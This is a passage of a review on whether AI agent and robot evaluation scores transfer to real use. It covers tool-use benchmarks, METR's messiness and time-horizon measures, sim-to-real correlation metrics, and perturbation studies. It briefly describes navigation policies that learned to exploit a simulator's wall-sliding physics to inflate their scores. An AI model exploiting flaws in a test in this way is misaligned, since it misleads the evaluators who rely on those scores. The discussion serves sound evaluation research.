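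*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that, with a benchmark of over 300 tools, about half of which belong to seven connected applications, such as a messenger, a shop and a stock-trading program. A random seed determines what the applications contain at the start and which calls fail, so evaluators can repeat a run that the agent can't predict. The hardest of the 47 tasks need more than 30 different tools and 60 calls. The best model succeeded 55.31% of the time, and three human volunteers using the same interface averaged 93.61%.

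A task's length is easy to count if the benchmark includes a correct solution. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) takes the list of correct actions for each task in τ²-bench and computes

steps = number of actions,
dependency depth = max(1, steps − 1),
tools = number of different action names.

The second formula assumes that each action depends on the one before, so it adds almost no information beyond the first. Ten independent lookups would get a depth of 9, although an agent could do them in any order.

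*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) defines dependencies more carefully. Two tools have a data-flow dependency if one needs the other's output, as when an account lookup needs a user ID from an earlier call. They have a control-flow dependency if one works only after the other has succeeded, even though no data passes between them. In ComplexMCP, an agent may have to speed up the network, find the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and obtain permission before it can send a message. A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as graphs with branches and parallel paths, not just as longer versions of single-step tasks.

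In at least some tests, agents fail more often as the number of tools or turns rises. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 78.2 with one available tool to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. *GuardianAgentBench* concludes that complexity reliably predicts failure. That may be too strong, since the seven-turn tasks could also be harder in other ways.

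How much a count affects performance also depends on the agent. Li and colleagues gave four models the tools they needed plus a growing number of irrelevant ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were hardly affected.

A tool count can also miss much of an environment's difficulty. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) replaces meaningful tool names with meaningless ones, so that agents have to find out by trial what each tool does. The models reliably completed sequences of tasks with normal names, but most completed none with scrambled names, even though the number of tools was no larger. This doesn't mean that these models would fail in an office, because real software usually has meaningful names.

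### Four training environments

Feature counts can also help in choosing where to train an agent. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). Training in one environment usually made the model perform worse in other environments, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know which training environments caused the smallest decline.

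They related the results to two features. State information richness is the average number of characters in the description the agent receives at each step. Planning complexity is the average number of steps the model took before this training, with a limit of 50 and failures counted as 50.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Success before training | Rank in the other environments after training |
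|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% | 4 |

The two environments that were fairly high on both features ranked best. Realism did not explain the ranking. After training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, the model succeeded in 13.0% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, which looks much more like SciWorld.

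With only four environments, many other pairs of features would fit the ranking equally well. Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The planning measure, average steps, counts each failure as 50 steps, and as a result it ranks the environments in exactly the same order as failure rate does. It largely restates how often this model fails, so it can't serve as an independent predictor of failure.

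The evidence on richness is better, because Liu and colleagues varied it directly. They added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue. They started from the same model as in the table, and the added text raised its success in the other environments by a relative 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. So more text in training can help an agent generalize, at least when the model is this small. The experiment does not show that agents fail more often in a target environment with longer descriptions.

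### METR's messiness ratings

Some important features of real work are hard to count, such as whether the instructions could be misunderstood. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, asked people to judge such features. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to distinguish real work from benchmark tasks and to affect agents' performance.

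| Concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Costly actions | A limited resource the agent can use up; a starting state that is hard to restore; a good chance of an irreversible mistake |
| A changing world | Changes that happen without the agent; opponents that exploit weak play; coordination in real time; difficulty telling the agent's own effects from other causes |
| Unclear success | Scoring that is not fully automatic; scoring rules that are not fully stated; a risk of meeting the stated goal but missing its purpose; no ready way to check an answer |
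| Unfamiliar work | A real-life source; a novel situation; a need to seek information; a need for the agent to modify itself or its tools; a need for the agent to improve its general abilities |

Some of the factors are defined quite exactly. For example, the factor for irreversible mistakes applies if a human professional at the 20th percentile of skill would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. Two contractors and a researcher labeled each factor as present or absent in each task, and the task's score was the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

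The tasks were 97 selected from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and the seven machine-learning research tasks of RE-Bench. The selected HCAST tasks take people between a minute and 30 hours, and the RE-Bench tasks take eight hours each. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8, so the tasks covered only the cleaner half of the scale. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

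Messier tasks tend to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues first predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in success rate relative to the prediction. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length.

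They then split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. Agents succeeded less often in the messier half, but they improved at a similar rate in both. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. There was no sign of a plateau in the messier half. These results cover messiness scores only up to 8.

Extending the 8.1-point slope to real work can produce impossible predictions. A research paper with a messiness score of 12 is 8.8 points messier than the average task, which would put its success rate 71 points below the prediction from its length, and below zero for most agents of that period. The score also gives every factor the same weight, so a novel situation counts as much as the risk of a single error that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because the models of the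 time seemed to struggle with them, and they warn that adjustments based on messiness may work less well for models released much later.

Newer benchmarks support that warning, although they test single features rather than the whole list. One condition in ScrambleToolBench reassigns a quarter of the tool names in the middle of a task, so the environment changes without any action by the agent. The share of tasks completed fell from 0.55 to 0.25 for Qwen 3.6 27B, but only from 1.00 to 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop was three times as large for the weaker model. Strong models still had trouble with other forms of mess in 2026. Li and colleagues found that agents often assumed a clean starting state, for example by paying for a shopping cart without checking whether it already contained something.

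A messier environment can even help an agent. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", but the report was called "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words in the instructions, found nothing and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. With about a hundred runs in total, some of the improvement may be chance, but people and the agent clearly found different things hard.

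### Human completion time

Kwa and colleagues' main measure of difficulty is simply how long a task takes a person. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful ones. The probability that an agent completes a task is then modeled as

p = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where t is the human time, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's "time horizon". For o3, the best model in the study, it was about 110 minutes.

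The logarithm of human time predicted average success well, accounting for about 80% of its variation across tasks. A single number can predict this much because many kinds of difficulty slow people down, including extra steps, missing information and dead ends. Human time also works for very different tasks, without anyone having to decide how much tools should count relative to steps.

The time a person needs for a task doesn't measure the risk of a mistake, since deleting a file may take ten seconds whether or not there is a backup. It also doesn't account for things that are hard for agents but not for people. After adjusting for task length, the models' results on individual tasks still correlated with one another, at 0.38 on average, so some tasks were harder or easier for models in general than human time would suggest.

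The time a task takes also depends on which human does it. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from one of their own software projects and gave them to the project's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The simplest task for the maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes but took a contractor 93. The models failed that task in all of their attempts, about 30 in total. Across the tasks, the agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times, probably because the agents, like the contractors, lacked knowledge of the project.

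Human completion times also contain errors. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Leaving out failed attempts makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because it excludes the people who got stuck. Human time can also fail to reflect the difference between a test inbox and a real one. If the mail program has a good search function, a person may find a message among 50,000 as quickly as among 500, even if the larger inbox would make an agent's scaffold lose its instructions.

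### One refund in two mailboxes

Suppose a customer named Ortiz writes that she has paid twice for the same order. The office assistant has to find her message, open it, look up the order, list the payments, refund the duplicate and reply. The test environment has 500 messages and 20 tools, with nobody else working in it. The live account has 50,000 messages and 300 tools, and a colleague may already have made the refund, so the assistant also has to check the team chat. All the numbers below are invented or follow from these assumptions.

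| Measure | Test | Live account |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed size of the mailbox | 250 kilobytes | 25 megabytes |
| Shortest script that succeeds | 6 instructions | 7 instructions |
| Possible tool sequences, log₁₀(bᵈ) | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Different tools needed | 6 | 7 |
| Text shown per step, if searches return ten results | 3,000 characters | 3,000 characters |
| Messiness | 1 | 5 |
| Time for an experienced clerk | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |

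The live account is 100 times as complex as the test when measured by size, and more than 3 billion times as complex when measured by the number of possible tool sequences. It is only slightly harder when measured by the length of the shortest script, the number of tools needed or the clerk's time. The amount of text per step is the same in both.

Messiness rises by 4 points because the live task comes from real life, the account changes while the agent works, a refund is hard to take back, and a person has to judge the result. Both versions require the agent to seek information, so that factor doesn't add to the difference. At METR's rate of 8.1 percentage points per factor, these four would lower the success rate by about 32 points, while the clerk's time would predict almost no drop. The factor for irreversible mistakes doesn't apply, even though the agent could send money to the wrong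 person, because its definition covers only the first half of the task and the refund comes in the second.

Which measure comes closest depends on the assistant. An assistant without a good search tool may never get through the larger mailbox. For one with a good search tool, the most likely serious failure is refunding Ortiz after a colleague has already done so. Checking for an earlier refund adds one instruction to the script and perhaps a minute to the clerk's time, so an evaluator who looked only at those two measures would have little reason to test for this failure.

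## When does a robot's score in simulation predict its score in reality?

An evaluator can find out whether a test result transfers by running the same agents in the test and target environments and checking whether the scores agree, without having to choose among complexity measures. Robotics researchers do this with a simulator and a physical robot. They use "predictivity" to mean how well scores in simulation predict scores in reality, regardless of what the simulator looks like.

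### One room, driven twice

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) studied whether the results of a 2019 navigation contest would hold on a real robot. The contest had taken place entirely in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces.

The researchers placed tall cardboard boxes as obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 meter laboratory room, in three arrangements of increasing difficulty. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into the simulator Habitat. Then they ran nine navigation models in both the real room and the simulated one, with the same starting points, goals and code. Each model was given the distance and direction to a goal and had to drive the robot there. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal. Each of the nine models made three attempts at five routes in each arrangement, for a total of 405 real runs and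 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

All nine models had been trained in simulation on scans of other buildings. They differed in their visual input (color images, depth images, or depth estimated from color) and in the simulator settings used during training.

Kadian and colleagues scored each model on success rate and path efficiency (the shortest path divided by the path taken, or 0 for a failed run). They calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine models. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship.

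The correlation between simulated and real scores was only 0.18 for success. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success in the real room varied widely, so the simulated score could hardly distinguish between them. For path efficiency the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality. The same model scored best in both, with 0.81 in simulation and 0.74 in reality, but two others that scored 0.80 in simulation scored only 0.58 and 0.61 in reality.

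### Sliding along walls

The main cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games. A real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Models that trained with sliding learned to drive into obstacles at an angle and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even if that line went through a wall, so the measured path could be shorter than the shortest possible one.

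Learned cheating can't be the whole explanation, though. Six of the nine models had trained with sliding turned off, and one of these had the largest overestimate, scoring 0.69 in simulation and 0.44 in reality. Sliding probably also helped models that just bumped into things often. If a test environment doesn't penalize mistakes, agents that make many of them will score too high, whether or not they have learned to exploit it.

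Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best of these 22 combinations had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, though five reversals remained. On average, path efficiency was about 0.10 higher in simulation than in reality under the contest settings, and about 0.05 lower under the tuned settings.

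The best setting had no movement error, even though real robots never move exactly as commanded. Adding an error model based on motion-capture measurements should have made the simulation more realistic, but it made the scores less predictive. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the error model may not have matched real conditions.

### Tuning and testing on the same nine models

Kadian and colleagues calculated the figures of 0.844 and 0.875 from the same models and real runs they used to choose the settings. This can overstate the improvement, because the highest of 22 correlations is probably high partly by chance. A better test would be to tune the simulator on some models and check it on others, preferably in a different room.

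This is less of a problem here than it could have been. The contest settings already had no movement error, so the only change that came out of the search was turning sliding off. There was also a good physical reason for that change that didn't depend on the correlation.

The size of the improvement is less certain. With only nine models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.97 for the tuned correlation of 0.875, and about −0.10 to 0.90 for the original 0.603. The improvement also depends heavily on one of the models that used estimated depth, which scored 0.37 in the contest simulator but 0.53 in reality. Recalculating from the published scores without this model gives a correlation for path efficiency of 0.79 before tuning and 0.91 after. Turning off sliding still helps, but the correlation rises by 0.12 instead of 0.27.

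### Pearson correlation and rank violations

The correlation in this experiment is Pearson's. If xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, no matter which line.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, describe two drawbacks. A simulator may rank every policy correctly and still get a lower r because the relationship is curved. And if all the policies perform about equally well in reality, small random differences can change r drastically. A rank correlation avoids the first problem, but it counts a reversal of two nearly equal policies as heavily as a reversal of a good one and a bad one. They therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

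violation(i, j) = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if simulation and reality order i and j differently, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

The formula finds each policy's worst misordering, measured by the difference in real scores between the two misordered policies, and averages these over all N policies. Zero means that the simulator ordered every pair correctly. The example below uses invented numbers for four policies and three simulators.

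| | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Policy B | 60% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Policy C | 50% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Policy D | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Pearson r | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average gap | | +24 points | 0 | 0 |

Simulator Y reverses B and C, whose real scores are 10 points apart. The worst violation is 0.10 for B and for C and zero for the other two, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.05. Simulator Z reverses C and D, whose real scores are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.15, three times as high. Both simulators have a rank correlation of 0.8.

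Simulator X has a perfect r and a perfect MMRV, because each of its scores is half the real score plus 50 points. Yet it gives policy D a success rate of 60% when the real rate is 20%. Neither measure detects an error in level. (A few real trials can help correct one, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).)

This also happens with real simulators. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 and an MMRV of 0 on two tasks, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. Each ranking also covered only three policies, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

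The MMRV is also limited because it can never exceed the difference between the best and worst real scores. If all the policies' real scores are within 3 points of each other, even a useless simulator will have an MMRV of 0.03 or less.

### SIMPLER and the gift-wrapped robot

Li and colleagues used these measures to check SIMPLER, their set of simulated environments for robot arms. Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving around boxes, because small errors in simulating contact can decide whether a grasp succeeds. They aimed to make the simulation "realistic enough" for its scores to correlate with real ones, without building an exact replica. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied the look of the real objects and robot, and adjusted the simulated joints until recorded commands produced the recorded movements.

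For six policies and three kinds of task, the average r was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Three of the six policies were versions of one model, including one from the beginning of training. A barely trained policy does badly in both simulation and reality, so including one makes a high r easier to get.

More convincing evidence comes from a weakness that Li and colleagues found in simulation before testing for it on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with one coloring of the robot arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with another. A second policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When the team then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift wrap, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

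### Simulators built from video

By 2026, researchers could build simulators with much less manual work. *SimFoundry*, by Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), turns one video of a scene into a physics simulation. *WorldComposer*, by Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), does this from panoramic images.

Others have replaced the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. In *RoboWorld*, by Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), the policy receives a real starting image and chooses an action, the world model generates the resulting view, and the policy chooses its next action from that view. After 30 simulated seconds, a vision-language model scores the video from 0 to 5. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a different world model, which receives the first image and the policy's whole sequence of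 actions. This is probably easier, since the policy never has to respond to a generated image.

The real scores used to check both world models came from policies in RoboArena, a network that runs real-robot trials in different places on the same type of robot. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) also used RoboArena to check a physics simulator and found a correlation of r = 0.96 with results from 752 real picking trials. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real trials and less certain correlations.

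Most of these figures come from the teams that built the simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements.)

| Study | Simulator | Policies | Tasks and trials | Pearson r | MMRV |
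|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SIMPLER | 6 | 3 kinds of task | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Physics, from video | 5 on four tasks, 3 on the others | 7 tasks | 0.911 | 0.018 |
| Lu and colleagues | Physics, from panoramas | 4 | 3 tasks, 20 real trials per configuration | 0.91 | – |
| *DREAM* | Reconstructed scenes | 3 | 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 |
| Jeon and colleagues | World model | 8 | 4,186 simulated trials from RoboArena scenes | 0.989 | – |
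| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 6 | 90 matched sessions per policy | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | REALM | 5 | 9 tasks | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| Same study | VLA-Arena | 5 | 9 tasks | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| Same study | SIMPLER | 5 | 7 tasks | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The policy counts are small, and some teams checked even less. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulation with reality on one task and three policies, two of which succeeded in both settings while the third failed in both. Extra simulated runs are easy to add, and *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that correlation estimates became more stable with 200 simulated starting positions. But extra runs don't reduce noise in the real scores or increase the number of policies.

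The meaning of a correlation also depends on what each point represents. Lu and colleagues plotted their four policies at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes and objects to unfamiliar ones. If every policy does worse at the harder levels in both simulation and reality, that alone will produce a high correlation, even if the simulated scores don't distinguish between the four policies.

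The correlation (r) between SIMPLER's scores and real-world scores was 0.924 in its builders' study and 0.402 in the 2026 comparison. The later study used a different robot and newer policies, and it deliberately changed the lighting, layout and wording of instructions, so it doesn't show that the first result was wrong. It does suggest that a simulator's correlation depends on the policies, tasks and conditions tested. It also depends on how the simulator is used. PolaRiS gets better correlations when policies first train briefly on its simulated data. Ranawaka and colleagues compared it with their own simulator using policies that had no extra training in either one, and found that PolaRiS's r was more than 0.59 lower.

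### World models that are too optimistic

World models learn mostly from recordings of robots, and if most of those recordings show successes, a world model may generate a success where a real robot would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models showed tasks as completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made the differences between policies look smaller. Simulator X showed the same pattern. *DreamTrue* and *GroundedDream* both used a physics simulator as the reference, not a real robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared a world model with real robots, using four types of policy at several stages of training. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the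 simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them.

As with pass rates for software agents, a robot's success rates in simulation and reality can match even when it fails in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore also compares how often each type of failure occurs and at what stage of the task.

Jeon and colleagues tested their world model on places where testing real robots would be difficult. They edited starting images so that the same scenes appeared to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and five other settings. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original RoboArena results, and they take this to mean that the method could evaluate policies before they are deployed in such places. But the real scores all came from ordinary rooms, so the result shows that the simulated ranking barely changed with the scenery. The real ranking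 in a mine could be different, for instance if dust affects some policies more than others.

### How to get a better correlation

Based on 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* recommends simulators in which policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. For each policy, the study scaled the damage from each kind of change so that the least damaging scored 0 and the most damaging scored 1, then averaged the scores over the policies. On real robots, unfamiliar objects did the most damage (1.00), followed by moved objects (0.68), reworded instructions (0.24) and changes in lighting or image quality (0.01). The order was the same in REALM, the simulator whose results correlated most strongly with real ones. In VLA-Arena, moved objects did far more damage than unfamiliar ones.

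This advice is sensible, but the evidence linking failure patterns to correlation comes from three simulators. Following it also requires real trials, which simulators are meant to reduce. The real scores are also noisy. With five trials on each of nine tasks, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points under each kind of change.

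The study also recommends giving policies a little training in the simulator before testing them there. Without it, a policy may fail only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's r from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved its MMRV to 0.015, even though some policies became worse at some tasks. With twenty demonstrations, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no training at all, probably because the policies had memorized the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes such as new wording. As with Habitat, the study chose the best number of demonstrations using the same policies on which it reports the improvement.

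Finally, it advises making simulators visually and physically realistic. As evidence, it reports that replacing the banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber changed the success rates but not the ranking. The study concludes that a simulator's fidelity matters more than whether its objects match the real ones. The experiment shows that the choice of object mattered little to the ranking in that task, but not that realism explains why one simulator predicts better than another, since the three simulators differ in many other ways.

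SIMPLER provides a more direct test. More realistic arm movements went with better rankings, but a more realistic appearance did not always help. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers. With no visual matching, the MMRV was 0.087. Adding a real background and realistic drawers without changing the robot arm made the rankings worse, raising the MMRV to 0.142. Matching the arm as well lowered it to 0.050. They attribute this to policies doing badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent. With only three policies, one reversed pair could account for much of the difference. Still, someone looking at the images would probably have found the half-matched scene more realistic than the unmatched one and expected it to predict better, and only the paired trials showed that it didn't.

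### From robots to office assistants

The method is easy to apply to software agents. A developer could run nine office assistants in a sandbox and in live accounts, plot the sandbox scores against the live scores, and calculate r and the MMRV.

Sandboxes can have flaws like wall-sliding. A mock payment tool might accept a refund request with no order number, which the real system would reject. The advance approvals in Chen and colleagues' simulated office are similar, because an agent loses nothing by never asking for permission. A developer who finds such a flaw can often fix it with one change, as Kadian and colleagues did.

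Software is easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings in one respect, because a developer can often run the same mail program in the test and in the live account, while nobody can copy the friction of a floor exactly. The developer then mainly has to simulate the people and the data. But human behavior is harder to copy than a room, because customers and colleagues react to what the agent does.

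Repeating a trial is also harder in live accounts. Kadian and colleagues could send nine models down the same route three times each because the boxes stayed where they were, but only one assistant can handle Ortiz's refund, and only once. To compare nine assistants, a developer would have to assign cases at random and compare averages, which takes many more cases. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared simulated and human customers by having people act out written instructions. However, they tested only one agent, so they could measure a gap but not a correlation across agents.

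A bigger difference is that Kadian and colleagues copied the room they were going to test in. The simulated room had the same boxes and routes as the real one, so its complexity was about the same. Their correlation of 0.875 reflects how well Habitat reproduced that room. It doesn't show whether a robot that does well among a few boxes will do well in a furnished house, and Kadian and colleagues say their room isn't suitable for measuring navigation performance. An office sandbox is usually both an imperfect copy of the live account and much smaller. A developer could separate the effects of these two differences by adding a third setting, a sandbox filled with a full-size copy of the live data. A drop in scores between the small sandbox and the large one would come from the added complexity, and a further drop in the live account would come from errors in the copy.

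## Why do results stop transferring as environments grow richer?

Comparing a small sandbox with a full-size one can show how much complexity lowers scores, but not why. The agent may meet something the test left out, or small errors may build up over a longer task. The developer may have tuned the agent to the test, or two complications may cause trouble only together. These mechanisms produce different patterns of results, so the right data can help tell them apart. A richer environment can also make a task easier.

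### Observation, action, transition and reward

The four mismatches to which Liu and colleagues attribute the sim-to-real gap each have a counterpart in office software.

| Part | What differs from the test | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent reads | A customer writes with typos or in another language |
| Action | What the agent can do | Two tools have the same name, and one has no description |
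| Transition | What happens after an action | The payment system times out or returns half a record |
| Reward | What counts as doing well | The test scores only correctness, but the company also pays for slow or expensive tools |

If this account is right, changing one part of a test should lower the score even when the task stays the same. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 short tool-use tasks, 22 kinds of change and 21 models. Typos and rewording (observation) lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding tools that resembled the right one (action) mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Replacing the result of the agent's first call with an error message (transition) lowered it by about 30 points, although the agent only had to try again. Misleading information about a tool's speed or cost (reward) lowered it by about 40 points.

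The sizes of these drops may be out of date, because much stronger models now exist. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models tested had at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were not reliably more robust. Error messages lowered one 32-billion-parameter model's score by 40 points and its 8-billion-parameter version's score by 30.

The label "reward" is also imprecise, because the researchers changed what the agent read and which tools it could choose, but not the scoring rule. Models often chose a tool whose name ended in "Budget" or "Fast" even though its description listed a higher cost.

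### The same request in English and Chinese

A typo rarely hides what a user wants, which may be why the observation changes did so little harm. A change of language does much more. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, translated the requests in an existing test into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and left the tools in English. A tool call counted as correct only if its name and every value in it exactly matched the expected answer. Liu and colleagues report these error rates from the study:

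| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. In most of the added failures, the models interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool but filled in a value, such as a city name, in Chinese when the tool accepted only English.

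The ranking didn't transfer well either. GPT-5 made more errors than three of the other four models in English, but the fewest in Chinese. Four of the ten pairs of models changed order, though DeepSeek and Llama were so close in Chinese that their reversal could be due to chance.

All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though their training data contains far less Igbo. Luo and colleagues found that models rarely copied Igbo words into a tool call, and that misunderstood requests made up a larger share of the errors. When the researchers translated everything except the words that the tool needed, several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors than with full translation, and some did at least as well as in English. The extra errors therefore came largely from a mismatch between the words in the request and the words the tool needed, rather than from unfamiliarity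 in general.

Some of the increase may come from the test itself. A translation may turn "queen-size bed" into "large bed", and the grader will fail an agent that doesn't guess the original wording. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that in another multilingual test, correcting the data and how the grader extracted answers shrank Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between English and French from 15.2 points to 0.8.

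Translation can also remove information that the agent needs. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a user who has two American contacts asks an agent to "Delete my contact from the US". In English, the singular "contact" implies there is only one, and the agent noticed the conflict and asked about it in all three runs. It failed all three runs in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian.

### Changing one thing in a longer task

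Experiments on longer tasks use the same method of holding the task fixed and switching one complication on or off. *SCOPER* (2026), a test for models that direct robots, pairs each task that has a planned failure with one that has the same scene and instruction but no failure. The version with the failure allows extra steps, so that a robot doesn't fail merely because recovering took time. For software, *C-World* (2026) places a layer between the agent and its tools, and this layer can return a timeout or an expired session instead of the real result.

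*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 50 tasks, half involving professional work in banking, consulting and law, and half involving work across several software applications. The study removed, added or falsified information in one place: the request, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. An automated check confirmed that each altered task could still be solved. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks.

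DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the original professional tasks, 88.0, but the seventh-best on the altered ones, 47.0. GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. Each model ran the 25 original tasks once, so luck may explain DeepSeek's narrow lead, but it is unlikely to explain a 41-point drop. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

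Xu and colleagues found that larger changes to an environment did not always do more harm to Hunyuan-3-High, the only model they examined in this way. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and advertising a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3. They suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, while with a false description everything still appears to work. Each figure comes from only about 20 altered tasks, and the tasks differed between the groups.

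### Errors over 20 and 200 steps

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 98% | 67% | 2% |

On these assumptions, agents rank the same on long tasks as on short ones, but their success rates change. A one-point difference in per-step reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Over 20 steps the better agent succeeds 1.2 times as often, and over 200 steps it succeeds more than 7 times as often.

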